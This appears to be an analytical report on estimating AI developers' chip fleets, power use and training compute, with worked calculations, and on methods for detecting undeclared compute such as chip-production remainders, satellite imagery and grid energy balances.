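
Nvidia also disclosed in its annual report for the fiscal year ending in January 2026 that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful part of its revenue through cloud companies that buy its chips. OpenAI describes itself in those words. By Epoch AI's central estimate, OpenAI used about 13% of the more than 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold. If it used 1.45 million H100e instead, its share was 11%. Either share is consistent with Nvidia's disclosure.

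### Anthropic's mixed fleet

Anthropic's power figure comes from its competitor OpenAI, which estimated in a memo to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI treats this as less reliable than OpenAI's figure for its own power and uses a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW.

Anthropic uses Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips, so Nvidia's sales mix can't be used as a proxy for Anthropic's fleet. Nvidia's and Google's chips have similar computing power per megawatt, about 977 H100e on average, and Epoch AI treats them as one group. It assumes that Trainium2s, which provide 754 H100e per megawatt, use about 52% of the power. The weighted average is roughly 865 H100e per megawatt, which gives an estimated total of 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 0.84 to 1.72 million.

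The estimate here depends less on the chip mix than on the power figure. Raising Trainium2's share of the power from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 million to 1.11 million.

Anthropic's spending suggests that it had fewer than 1.19 million H100e. It reportedly spent $6.8 billion on computing in 2025, 42% as much as OpenAI, but had 74% as much power according to the memo. If its spending also grew steadily during the year, it reached an annual rate of about $10.8 billion by the end. That is $1.03 per H100e-hour for 1.19 million H100e, compared with $1.61 for OpenAI's 1.74 million. At OpenAI's price, Anthropic could have afforded only about 770,000 H100e, which is below Epoch AI's interval.

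TPUs and Trainium2s cost less to rent than Nvidia chips of equal speed, which plausibly explains part of the gap. Anthropic may also have added most of its capacity near the end of the year, so that the annual total understates its rate of spending by December. The two Amazon campuses built for Anthropic support the higher figure, because they provided it with roughly 500,000 to 700,000 H100e, and it rented many Nvidia chips and TPUs elsewhere. A total of about 1 million H100e seems more likely than 770,000, but the conflict is a reason to put limited trust in the middle of the interval.

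Later estimates may have better data. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for a stock-market listing, that Anthropic plans to set up its own data centres. Observers would not have to guess how a cloud company divides such sites among its customers.

### Evidence from a single site

Satellite images show when builders finish a hall and when they install the equipment around it. The cooling equipment is the most informative, because nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat the site must remove. For example, if an image shows 60 chillers, each rated by its maker to remove 2 megawatts of heat, and ten are spares, the site can cool about 100 megawatts of IT equipment. Building permits may state the planned electrical load, and generator permits may list the number and size of the generators.

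This evidence gives an upper limit on a site's power use but doesn't identify the chips. The 100 megawatts in the example would power 69,000 H100s or 48,000 GB200s, and the GB200s would have 75% more computing power in total. To tell which chips are installed, an analyst needs a company statement, a supplier's announcement or at least the opening date. Cooling equipment may also be installed months before the servers, so a count of chillers can overstate the real capacity.

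SpaceX's Colossus sites are a useful test because the company has disclosed both chips and power. By April 2026 the two sites had 200,000 Hoppers, about 140,000 GB200s and 110,000 GB300s. At Epoch AI's watts per chip, these chips have a rated IT power of about 830 megawatts. SpaceX puts the two sites at about 1.0 gigawatts of "compute power", about 21% more.

A PUE of 1.2 would account for the difference almost exactly, so SpaceX may have included cooling in its figure, even though "compute power" sounds like IT power. Or the site may have more network and storage equipment than usual. That would require adding 38% to the servers' rated power, which is just above the top of Epoch AI's range, though the excess could be due to rounding in SpaceX's figure. SpaceX's wording proves little about OpenAI's, but it makes a 10% chance that OpenAI meant total power seem rather low.

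Utilities have better data on electricity use than satellites provide, but they have trouble interpreting it. An employee of an electricity company in Virginia asked Newkirk and colleagues about a data centre whose owner claims it needs 100 megawatts: "how much demand is that really?" The 100 megawatts could be for servers already installed or for an expansion the owner hopes to pay for later. Owners often ask for a larger grid connection than they need at first and fill the building gradually, according to the IEA, so the size of a connection is a poor guide to how many chips it supplies.

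**Mixed-use sites.** A single meter may cover both AI chips and ordinary servers for websites, storage and business software. If a campus has 200 megawatts of rated IT power and ordinary servers use 20% to 50% of it, 100 to 160 megawatts remain for AI. If the chips could be anything from H100s to GB200s, then even with an exact power figure, the estimate ranges nearly threefold, from 69,000 to 194,000 H100e.

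Meters that record power many times a second could help separate the two uses. When thousands of chips train a large model, they pause together to exchange results, and their power use drops. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that the power use of a cluster of 80,000 chips could swing by about 24 megawatts within 20 milliseconds. Ordinary billing meters average out these swings. Data-centre owners are also installing batteries to smooth them before they reach the grid.

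**On-site generation.** A site that generates its own electricity may barely appear in a utility's sales figures. The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, where grid connections are slow. Plans are a poor guide to how much will be built. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on the agency's report, puts proposed on-site capacity at 70 GW and the amount under construction at 5.6 GW.

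Generator ratings also overstate demand. Gas turbines break down and need maintenance, and AI loads change quickly, so the IEA estimates that a site without a grid connection has to build 30 to 70% more capacity than its demand. A permit for 300 megawatts of turbines would then imply demand of 176 to 231 megawatts. If the site also has a grid connection, the turbines may supply only part of its power or serve only as a backup, and the permit is almost no help in estimating the site's total demand.

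### Reporting rules

Few official rules fill these gaps. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required disclosure of the energy used to train general-purpose models, but most of its other environmental disclosures are voluntary. According to de Vries-Gao, when members of the European Parliament objected, the European Commission replied only that it would evaluate the law within two years of its application.

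Germany's Energy Efficiency Act requires new data centres to have a PUE of at most 1.2 from July 2026, and existing ones to reach 1.3 by 2030. These limits narrow the range of PUE values to assume for German sites, and make de Vries-Gao's 1.2 a reasonable upper limit for the newest of them. They don't show how much power a site uses or how much of that goes to AI.

Even a complete figure for training energy doesn't show which chips were used. The 20,000 H100s in Newkirk and colleagues' example use about 49 GWh in 90 days. At the same power utilisation and PUE, GB200s with 75% more rated computing power in total could use the same energy in the same time. For an outsider to estimate how much computing a developer did from its reported energy use, the developer would also have to name its chips.

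## From chips in operation to training compute

Bitcoin mining machines do only one job, but an accelerator may help train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next. Its owner may also use it to rank advertisements or rent it to another company. So even a perfect count of the chips in operation would not show how much computing went into any one model.

For a single training run, the calculation is:

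training FLOP = chips used × rated FLOP/s × MFU × seconds

The number of chips used for training is the hardest factor to estimate. It depends on how many chips an AI lab has, which is unclear when the lab belongs to a larger company, and on how the lab divides them among training, experiments and serving users.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now SpaceXAI) together used fewer than 4 million of the roughly 16 million H100e running at the end of 2025. Its later estimates, in the announcement of its chip users explorer, also cover the AI labs inside Google and Meta.

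| Developer | Million H100e | 90% range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |

The five labs together account for about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the total. Nobody has a full breakdown of the other 10 million. Epoch AI's list of likely users includes smaller developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and AI systems for video, biology, robotics and recommendations.

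The ranges for DeepMind and Meta's lab are the widest, because outsiders can estimate how many chips the parent companies own but not how the companies divide them. Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud is of limited help, because Cloud runs DeepMind's Gemini models for businesses as well as renting chips to outside customers. Google also didn't specify whether it meant half of the power, the money or the computing speed.

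Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models account for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, though both percentages are largely guesses. The average is 46%, or about 1.58 million of the 3.42 million H100e that Google had running. With other plausible values, DeepMind's share could be from 32% to 67%.

The outside evidence on Google is hard to reconcile. SemiAnalysis estimated that training at DeepMind took about 40% of Google's compute. None of that would count as cloud use, so only 10% would be left for consumer Gemini, search, advertising, maps and everything else outside Cloud. Google's accounts also suggest a large research effort, with $16.8 billion spent in 2025 on a category that is mostly shared AI research, compared with OpenAI's $19 billion of R&D expenses. Nobody outside Google knows how much of the $16.8 billion paid for computing, but if half did, at $1 per H100e-hour,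 DeepMind's research alone would have used nearly 1 million H100e.

Early in 2025 Meta said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, which includes recommending posts and advertisements, rather than to generative AI. The AI lab could still have received more than half of the AI chips, because core spending also includes things that have nothing to do with AI. If 70% of Meta's capital spending went to AI and the core business received 51% of the total, recommendation systems could have taken as little as 21% of the total, or 30% of the AI spending. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommendations used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 81% for the lab's share, and calls the choice "pretty rough".

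### Training, experiments and inference

Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on computing in 2024. Of this, $3 billion went to training, about $2 billion to research and $1.8 billion to inference. Nobody outside the company knows how it separates training from research, so Epoch AI combines them as R&D, which took 74% of the total. The reports relied on investor documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections. In 2025 R&D's share fell to about half.

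To find how much of the R&D compute went to final training runs, Epoch AI estimated what these runs cost three companies by rearranging the training formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (rated FLOP/s × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

It then compared the costs with each company's reported R&D compute spending, allowing a quarter between the spending and a model's release.

| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
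|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share is higher largely because of Hailuo 02, a video model whose final run may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the company's share would be about 12%. This figure is a lower bound because the R&D total still includes whatever MiniMax spent on Hailuo experiments.

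These percentages are shares of spending, and therefore roughly of chip time, but not of FLOP. Chips do less useful arithmetic per hour during experiments, because jobs fail and researchers stop to fix them, so final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of FLOP than of spending.

Anthropic seems to have kept more of its compute for research. Epoch AI cites a press report that the company spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, about 60% of its reported $6.8 billion of cloud spending. The filing for its stock-market listing gives a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. The bill was $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, according to *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of the 2026 bill went to R&D and an estimated less than a third to serving customers, according to *Anthropic's IPO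 filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Anthropic thus spent at least $4.5 billion on R&D compute in those six months, more than it reportedly spent on training in all of 2025.

The balance between training and inference differs in other parts of the industry. Coignion, Bugeau and colleagues (2026) modelled text-to-video services in *Measured from the feed* and found that inference uses about two-thirds of their electricity and training a third. The training figure is a rough estimate, scaled up from a few published runs of small models by assuming 20 to 40 runs a year across all video developers.

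A company can also quickly change how it divides its computing capacity, and an annual average would not show the shift. *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investment newsletter UncoverAlpha, reports that OpenAI borrowed capacity from its research division in March 2025 to serve a rush of new users drawn by a craze for making pictures with ChatGPT.

### Where training and inference overlap

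Developers usually begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model attempts many problems, software grades the attempts, and training makes the better kinds of answer more likely. Generating these attempts counts as inference, even though they are used for training.

Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It generates 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) while attempting tasks, and the developer trains it on 2 trillion of them. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on one takes about 6.

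- Writing the attempts takes 2.0×10^24 FLOP.
- Training on the selected ones takes 1.2×10^24 FLOP.

An analyst who counted only the tokens used for training would miss more than 60% of the FLOP.

Writing also uses the chips less efficiently. For the Chinese companies' models, Epoch AI assumed an MFU of 15 to 35% in pretraining and much less in reinforcement learning. Its article gives the reinforcement learning range as 5 to 20% in the main text but 1 to 10% in the appendix, a sign of how little evidence there is. If the MFU in the example is 10% for writing and 35% for training, writing takes 85% of the chip time. Most of the servers' activity would then look like inference, although the company could reasonably record all of it as R&D.

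This also affects estimates of a whole run. Suppose half of a run's chip time is pretraining at an MFU of 35% and half is reinforcement learning at 10%. The average is 22.5%, so an analyst who used 35% throughout would overestimate the run's FLOP by 56%.

AI agents that do research blur the division further. An agent that writes code and analyses experiments for its developer runs on the same kind of server as one that works for a paying customer. The chips running it do inference, but for research, and the experiments it starts may include small training runs. Anthropic's figure of less than a third covers only serving customers, so the share of its chips doing inference of any kind could be much higher.

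The type of chip and the site also don't show what job is running. Forlini reports from Anthropic's filing that the company has built software that assigns work across Amazon's, Google's, Nvidia's and AMD's chips at several cloud companies. Anthropic can move a job from one supplier to another without buying or switching off anything.

### A worked example

Suppose OpenAI used 10 to 50% of its estimated 1.74 million H100e for a single training run of 90 to 120 days, with 16-bit arithmetic and an MFU of 30 to 45%. These ranges are only illustrations.

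| Factor | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e on the run | 174,000 | 870,000 | 5.0 |
| Rated FLOP/s per H100e | 9.89×10^14 | 9.89×10^14 | 1.0 |
| MFU | 30% | 45% | 1.5 |
| Length in days | 90 | 120 | 1.3 |
| **Training FLOP** | **4.0×10^26** | **4.0×10^27** | **10** |

Uncertainty about the share of the fleet used accounts for about 70% of this tenfold range, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply. If OpenAI disclosed that it had used exactly 20% of its chips, the range would narrow to between 8×10^26 and 1.6×10^27.

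The size of the fleet is also uncertain. The top of Epoch AI's range is 1.75 times the bottom, a wider spread than for MFU or duration but much narrower than for the share. Including this uncertainty widens the estimate of training compute to between 2.9×10^26 and 5.1×10^27, a 17.5-fold spread. An exact chip count would reduce the spread to tenfold, while an exact share would reduce it to 3.5-fold. Better data on chip sales and power would therefore narrow the estimate only a little.

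The formula also assumes that OpenAI did one very large run. Epoch AI points out that a lab with 1 million H100e could do dozens of runs at once on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

### Two models with known chip-hours

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, to test the formula. Meta's paper on the Llama 3 models (Grattafiori et al.) gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP of training compute and an MFU of 38 to 43%. Meta's summary page for the model lists 30.84 million H100-hours.

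1. Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 gives 1.11×10^11 chip-seconds.
2. At the full rated speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips would have performed 1.10×10^26 FLOP in that time.
3. At an MFU of 38 to 43%, they would have performed 4.2×10^25 to 4.7×10^25.

The result is 10 to 24% above Meta's figure, probably mostly because of lost time. The MFU covers only the time when the chips were training, but the chip-hours also include interruptions, and Meta reported that its run made progress a little over 90% of the time. Dividing Meta's FLOP by the chips' rated maximum over all the chip-hours gives an average MFU of 35%.

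A second way to estimate training compute needs no information about chips:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the same as Meta's own figure. Meta probably calculated that figure in much the same way, so the match is weaker evidence than the comparison with chip-hours.

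The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the size, amount of training data and chip-hours of its DeepSeek-V3 model in a 2024 technical report. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, so the formula should count only those. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, this gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Using all 671 billion would make the estimate 18 times too high.

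DeepSeek reported that pretraining took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with the same rated speed but slower links between chips. At their rated 16-bit speed, the H800s could have performed 9.5×10^24 FLOP in that time, which puts their MFU at about 35%, the same as Meta's. But DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, for which the chips' rated speed is twice as high. Measured against that speed, the MFU was about 17%. An analyst who combined the 8-bit speed with an MFU of 35% would estimate about twice the true training compute.

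The method based on size and data is hard to apply to OpenAI's recent models because the company publishes neither. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, took 1×10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP, and that training the video model Sora Turbo took 10^24 to 10^26, a hundredfold range. Reinforcement learning adds more uncertainty. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that this extra training used 1% to 30% as much compute as training the underlying model. For closed models, this method is therefore often no more precise than starting from chips.

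### Narrowing the ranges

For OpenAI's GPT-4.5, chips provide better evidence of training compute than model size and training data do. Epoch AI estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained the model on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days in 2024. At an MFU of 35%, this comes to between 1.1×10^26 and 4.9×10^26 FLOP.

The GPT-4.5 estimate also suggests how much of its fleet OpenAI was willing to use at once. If the fleet grew steadily between Epoch AI's estimates for the ends of 2023 and 2024, it had around 200,000 H100e midway through the run, and GPT-4.5 used 20 to 50% of them. R&D received 74% of OpenAI's compute spending at the time, but about half in 2025. At the 2025 share, a new run given the same proportion of R&D compute would use 14 to 34% of the fleet.

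Both disclosed runs averaged an MFU of 35%, so 30 to 40% is a reasonable range for pretraining, and 45% looks too high for the average over a whole run. The example's range for duration, however, looks too narrow, because GPT-4.5's range of 90 to 165 days is wider.

| Factor | Illustrative range | Revised range |
|---|---|---|
| Share of OpenAI's fleet | 10–50% | 14–34% |
| MFU | 30–45% | 30–40% |
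| Length in days | 90–120 | 90–165 |
| **Training FLOP** | **4.0×10^26 to 4.0×10^27** | **5.6×10^26 to 3.3×10^27** |

The top of the revised range is still six times the bottom, even without allowing for errors in the chip count. The range also depends heavily on a single earlier run, whose size is an estimate.

OpenAI's budget makes the upper end look unlikely. Half of its fleet at the end of 2025 was 870,000 H100e. If final runs used 9.6% of those chips' time for a year, matching their share of cost in 2024, they would total about 9×10^26 FLOP at an MFU of 35%. A single run at the top of the revised range would use 31% of a year's R&D compute. OpenAI could have chosen to do that, but it would have been a sharp change from 2024. This check is not fully independent, since GPT-4.5 makes up much of the 9.6%.

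Meta's largest disclosed run of 2025 was also smaller than its hardware allowed. The company built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in late 2024 and said it would train leading models there. But it trained Llama 4 Behemoth, which it never released, on 32,000 H100s. That was about 13% of the 248,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Meta's AI lab had at the end of 2024. An outsider who assumed that Behemoth used the whole cluster would have overestimated the number of chips threefold.

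A smaller developer may have to use a larger share of its chips. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5×10^26 FLOP to train, which would have occupied all 200,000 Hopper chips at xAI's Colossus 1 for 84 days at an MFU of 35%. If xAI had spread the work over six months, it would still have needed nearly half of those chips. Reinforcement learning at a lower MFU would have taken more chip time.

A sound estimate of how much training compute a developer could use may still be a poor predictor of how much its next model takes. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI, although OpenAI's fleet was growing about fourfold a year. Earlier generations of GPT had each taken around 100 times as much as the one before. Extrapolating from either trend would have predicted a large increase. The revised range above therefore applies to a very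 large run on OpenAI's fleet, and the company may release several models that took far less.

### Anthropic's pretraining delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developer intends). Smaller-scale research continued.

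Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many chips the run will use. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, according to Forlini. At the $1.03 to $1.61 per H100e-hour that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have paid at the end of 2025, this would rent 1.6 to 2.5 million H100e for the quarter. If the run used 300,000 of them at an MFU of 35%, it would perform about 3.8×10^26 FLOP of pretraining in six weeks, not far below the estimate for all of Grok 4's training.

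The delay moves that pretraining out of the six weeks, but chip makers' sales and the number of chips in operation stay the same. Anthropic can use the chips to serve customers or run experiments, and it has good reason to, because it has already committed to paying for much of its capacity.

Electricity use might change slightly. If all 300,000 H100e were H100s, their servers would be rated at about 380 megawatts in total. They would draw around 290 megawatts at 75% of that rating, which is typical of long training jobs, or 230 megawatts if the replacement work used only 60%. The difference of about 60 megawatts is 0.3% of the 20 gigawatts or more that AI draws worldwide, far too small to detect in an estimate of the total. If the replacement work were as intensive as pretraining, electricity use would not change.

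An analyst who knew how many chips Anthropic had and assumed it started large runs on its usual schedule would have counted weeks of training that never happened.

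## Whether the method can reveal undeclared compute

Compute can be hidden when a known company keeps its totals private, as Google does with its TPUs, or when someone runs an undeclared facility.

For known companies, an analyst at least knows whose accounts, contracts and buildings to examine. The resulting estimates are useful but imprecise. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's TPUs at almost 4 million H100e, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. That range spans 1.4 million H100e, equivalent to 14 clusters of 100,000 H100s each.

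An undeclared facility has no published accounts. It could show up in the chip data only as part of the remainder when the chips accounted for are subtracted from the chips produced. Bitcoin analysts don't need this subtraction, because a secret mine counts towards the public hash rate like any other mine.

### The remainder

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) of the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, use the remainder to set an upper bound on the size of a hidden cluster. They start from Epoch AI's figures for the end of 2025.

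1. Chip makers had sold 20.2 million H100e.
2. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to named owners, which leaves 4.5 million.
3. About 1.12 million of the rest were in China. The other 3.36 million belonged to a mixture of smaller known companies and unknown owners.
4. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unexplained. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

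The fourth step is a judgement, and using the whole 3.36 million would more than triple the limit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that there is no definitive breakdown of who owns the world's AI compute. Even a million unexplained H100e would not point to a secret facility, because smuggled chips could account for about two-thirds of them. Epoch AI's ownership figures don't model smuggled chips separately, and its central estimate of the chips diverted to China is 660,000 H100e.

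The error in the production figure is a bigger problem. A 10% error would put the remainder off by 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's entire estimated fleet at the end of 2025 (1.74 million). A cluster of 100,000 H100s is 0.5% of production. To tell such a cluster from zero with 95% confidence, an analyst would need a remainder with a standard error below about 61,000 H100e, or 0.3% of production. Epoch AI's counts of Nvidia's two main chip generations differed from the company's own totals by 8% and 15%. The cluster also gets harder to detect as the stock grows. If chip makers have sold 53 million H100e by the end of 2026, it will be 0.2% of the total.

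Another weakness is that the two sides of the subtraction aren't separate measurements. Epoch AI bases its ownership estimates on its own sales totals. For Nvidia's chips, it mostly multiplies total sales by each large customer's share of Nvidia's revenue, then puts the rest under "Other". If true sales were 10% higher, at 22.2 million H100e, and Epoch AI allocated all of them by fixed shares, it would trace 17.3 million to named owners and leave 4.95 million. The extra 2 million H100e would raise the remainder by less than half a million. Chips that never appeared in any seller's revenue, or in any other record the analysts use, would not affect the remainder.

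Knowing a chip's owner also doesn't show where the chip is. A company could run an undeclared site with chips it bought openly, and a chip listed under "Other" may be in a publicly known data centre.

### Independent and shared errors

Combining many estimates can reduce the error in a total, but only if the estimates go wrong for different reasons. Suppose the 20 million H100e consisted of ten kinds of chip with 2 million H100e each, and each count had a typical error of 10%, or 200,000. If the errors were independent, some counts would be too high and others too low. The typical error of the total would be the square root of the sum of the squares:

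√(10 × 200,000²) ≈ 632,000 H100e

That is 3.2% of the total. If all ten errors had the same cause, such as a price report that was too high, they would add up to 2 million, or 10%. Even the smaller error is six times the size of a 100,000-chip cluster.

Epoch AI gives a range for each of five leading AI developers, and the central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100e. If the errors are independent and each range is roughly symmetric, the total is uncertain by about 1.1 million either way. If the errors all go in the same direction, it is uncertain by 2.3 million.

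Actual estimates of AI compute fall somewhere between these cases, because they share many sources. Epoch AI takes the shares of Nvidia's sales that went to Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google mainly from analysts at Bloomberg and Omdia. A mistake about Nvidia's prices would also push the counts for all four buyers in the same direction.

Agreement between the analysts also can't test the total, though it can support the estimated split between buyers. Omdia estimated numbers of chips and Bloomberg estimated shares of revenue, so Epoch AI scales Omdia's figures to make their total consistent with Bloomberg's.

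### How many chips researchers could place

A better check would start from the clusters and calculate how much of chip production they account for. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They included a system if it was on a single campus and, when it started running, had at least 1% of the leading system's performance. The table compares the chips in confirmed systems with public estimates of production up to 2025.

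| Chip | Estimated production | In identified clusters | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 2.5–4.5 million | 830,000 | 18–33% |
| Nvidia A100 | 1.5–3 million | 234,000 | 8–16% |
| AMD MI300 | 400,000 | 72,000 | 18% |
| Google TPUs | over 4 million | 95,000 | under 3% |
| Nvidia H20 | 1 million | none | 0% |
| All chips, including others | 9.6–13.1 million | 1.2 million | 9–12.5% |

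(The paper gives 20 to 37% for the H100 and H200, but its own chip numbers work out slightly lower.)

Pilz and colleagues think they covered 10 to 20% of the computing power of the world's AI supercomputers in March 2025. They found a plausible match for about half of the 25 largest known training runs, and official confirmation for only a third.

Around nine in ten chips were therefore in no identified cluster, and most of them presumably belonged to ordinary companies that had not published the details. The dataset included 149,000 of the 350,000 H100s that Meta said it owned, but only 8,000 of the 170,000 that Google reportedly acquired in 2024 and none of the 180,000 attributed to Apple. Nvidia and AMD sell to many companies, and both gain from publicity about successful projects. Google mostly used its TPUs itself and had less reason to describe where they were. A chip's absence from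 such a dataset is therefore very weak evidence that anyone is hiding it.

The production estimates were no more precise. Those for the H100 and H200 alone differed by 2 million chips, enough for twenty clusters of 100,000 chips each.

Coverage has since improved to an estimated 44% of computing power in Epoch AI's September 2026 survey of sites. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* now lists 96 sites with a combined IT power of 15.1 GW. Subtracting these sites' computing power from total production would still leave tens of millions of H100e, nearly all in legitimate use.

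### Tracking chips or finding buildings

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that inspectors should track chips instead of searching for data centres. They assume that the inspectors face a well-resourced government.

Their main reason is that the sites of concern may be small. Developers are learning to spread one training run across several places, so 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each might replace a single cluster of 100,000. A site with 5,000 H100s needs only about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. Around 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 megawatts when they wrote, so a 6-megawatt site would not attract attention. Chips are also becoming more efficient, so a site with the same computing power needs less electricity every year.

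They add that chips are closer than data centres to what an agreement would regulate. Most data centres do no AI work, and some run secret government networks that no state would willingly open to foreign inspectors. The chip supply chain is also narrow, with fewer than 20 factories making the processors for AI chips, while medium and large data centres number in the hundreds or thousands.

Searching for buildings is most promising for large sites. At Epoch AI's figure of 1,453 watts per chip, 100,000 H100s in one place need about 145 megawatts of IT power. They also need cooling equipment on a scale that Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers hub* describes as hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program that classifies satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. They estimate that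 10 megawatts supports about 10,000 H100s, though Epoch AI's figure implies about 7,000.

The 10-megawatt figure comes from one small test, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn against treating it as a firm limit. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but the test didn't involve owners who were trying to avoid discovery. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, but that concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult.

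Satellites therefore work best for finding a single large cluster, which the remainder can't reveal because it makes up a tiny share of world production. They help much less with many small sites. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI says that some data centres will be too obscure to find, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

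Other records can narrow the search for undeclared compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using documents from companies that supply data centres with specialised equipment, since a site needs much more than chips. It also suggests combining these documents and satellite images with inspections of suspect sites.

Scher and Thiergart accept that an agreement would benefit from monitoring both chips and construction. They also think watching data centres may be enough for domestic regulation, where inspectors face less determined opponents. Their preference for monitoring chips depends heavily on how well developers can train a model across distant sites. They expect a government to accept the extra cost of such training, but say they have only a cursory understanding of the research.

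### Energy balances on local grids

Electricity meters provide a check whose errors don't depend on chip prices. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) studies the smallest site that power monitoring on the US grid could detect. In its simulations, splitting a training run between sites usually adds little to the computing the run needs, which supports Scher and Thiergart's main concern.

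The smallest site that Parshall considers has 16 H100s, the most computing power that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unregistered. Its servers, including the chips, draw about 16 kilowatts. Cooling raises this to around 26 kilowatts, about as much as 20 average American homes use.

One way to look for such a load is an energy balance, which utilities already use against theft:

unbilled electricity = electricity entering a local line − electricity billed to its customers − losses in wires and transformers

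This is also a remainder, but meters measure its two largest terms and the total is small. A load of 26 kilowatts is about 0.01% of what passes through a large transmission substation, but around 1% of the peak load on one of the three wires in a typical feeder, the line that carries power from a local substation to its customers. In data from the California Institute of Technology campus, the balance had background noise of 3.6 to 5.3 kilowatts, so a 26-kilowatt load switching on would be five to seven times as large as the noise. This is encouraging, but it comes from one campus, and Parshall found no public data from the instruments that utilities install at the head of their feeders.

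The main precedent is in British Columbia. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers there were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 97 megawatts. Parshall estimates from police records that a typical grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, close to the load of 16 H100s with cooling. The utility, BC Hydro, cut the theft by more than 80%. Its energy balance used about 9,000 measuring points, most of them on devices it already had.

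The feeder balance can't account for most of that cut, because theft had been falling since 2012 and the balance came into use only from 2015. BC Hydro attributes the whole reduction to its smart-meter programme, which also included other data analysis and field visits. The figures are the utility's own, and an opposition politician disputed them at the time. Much of this detail comes from the paper's appendices, which Parshall says an AI model wrote.

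Parshall concedes several limits.

- The study leaves out power generated off the grid.
- It assumes that inspectors can trust the meters. This is reasonable for a government checking its own country, but much less so for one checking a rival.
- An energy balance can reveal only electricity that no meter bills. The growers in British Columbia were stealing theirs, while a company with undeclared chips may pay for every kilowatt-hour.

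If customers pay for their electricity, inspectors would have to examine the customers' own meters. Computing equipment that runs day and night draws power at an unusually steady rate. Of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six drew power almost as steadily in a typical month. This search raises privacy and legal questions that the paper sets aside. It could also produce too many false alarms. The United States has roughly 200,000 feeders, so one false alarm a day on each would mean 6 million a month.

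Where the meters don't settle the question, inspectors could visit sites at random. The number of visits they need is approximately:

visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)]

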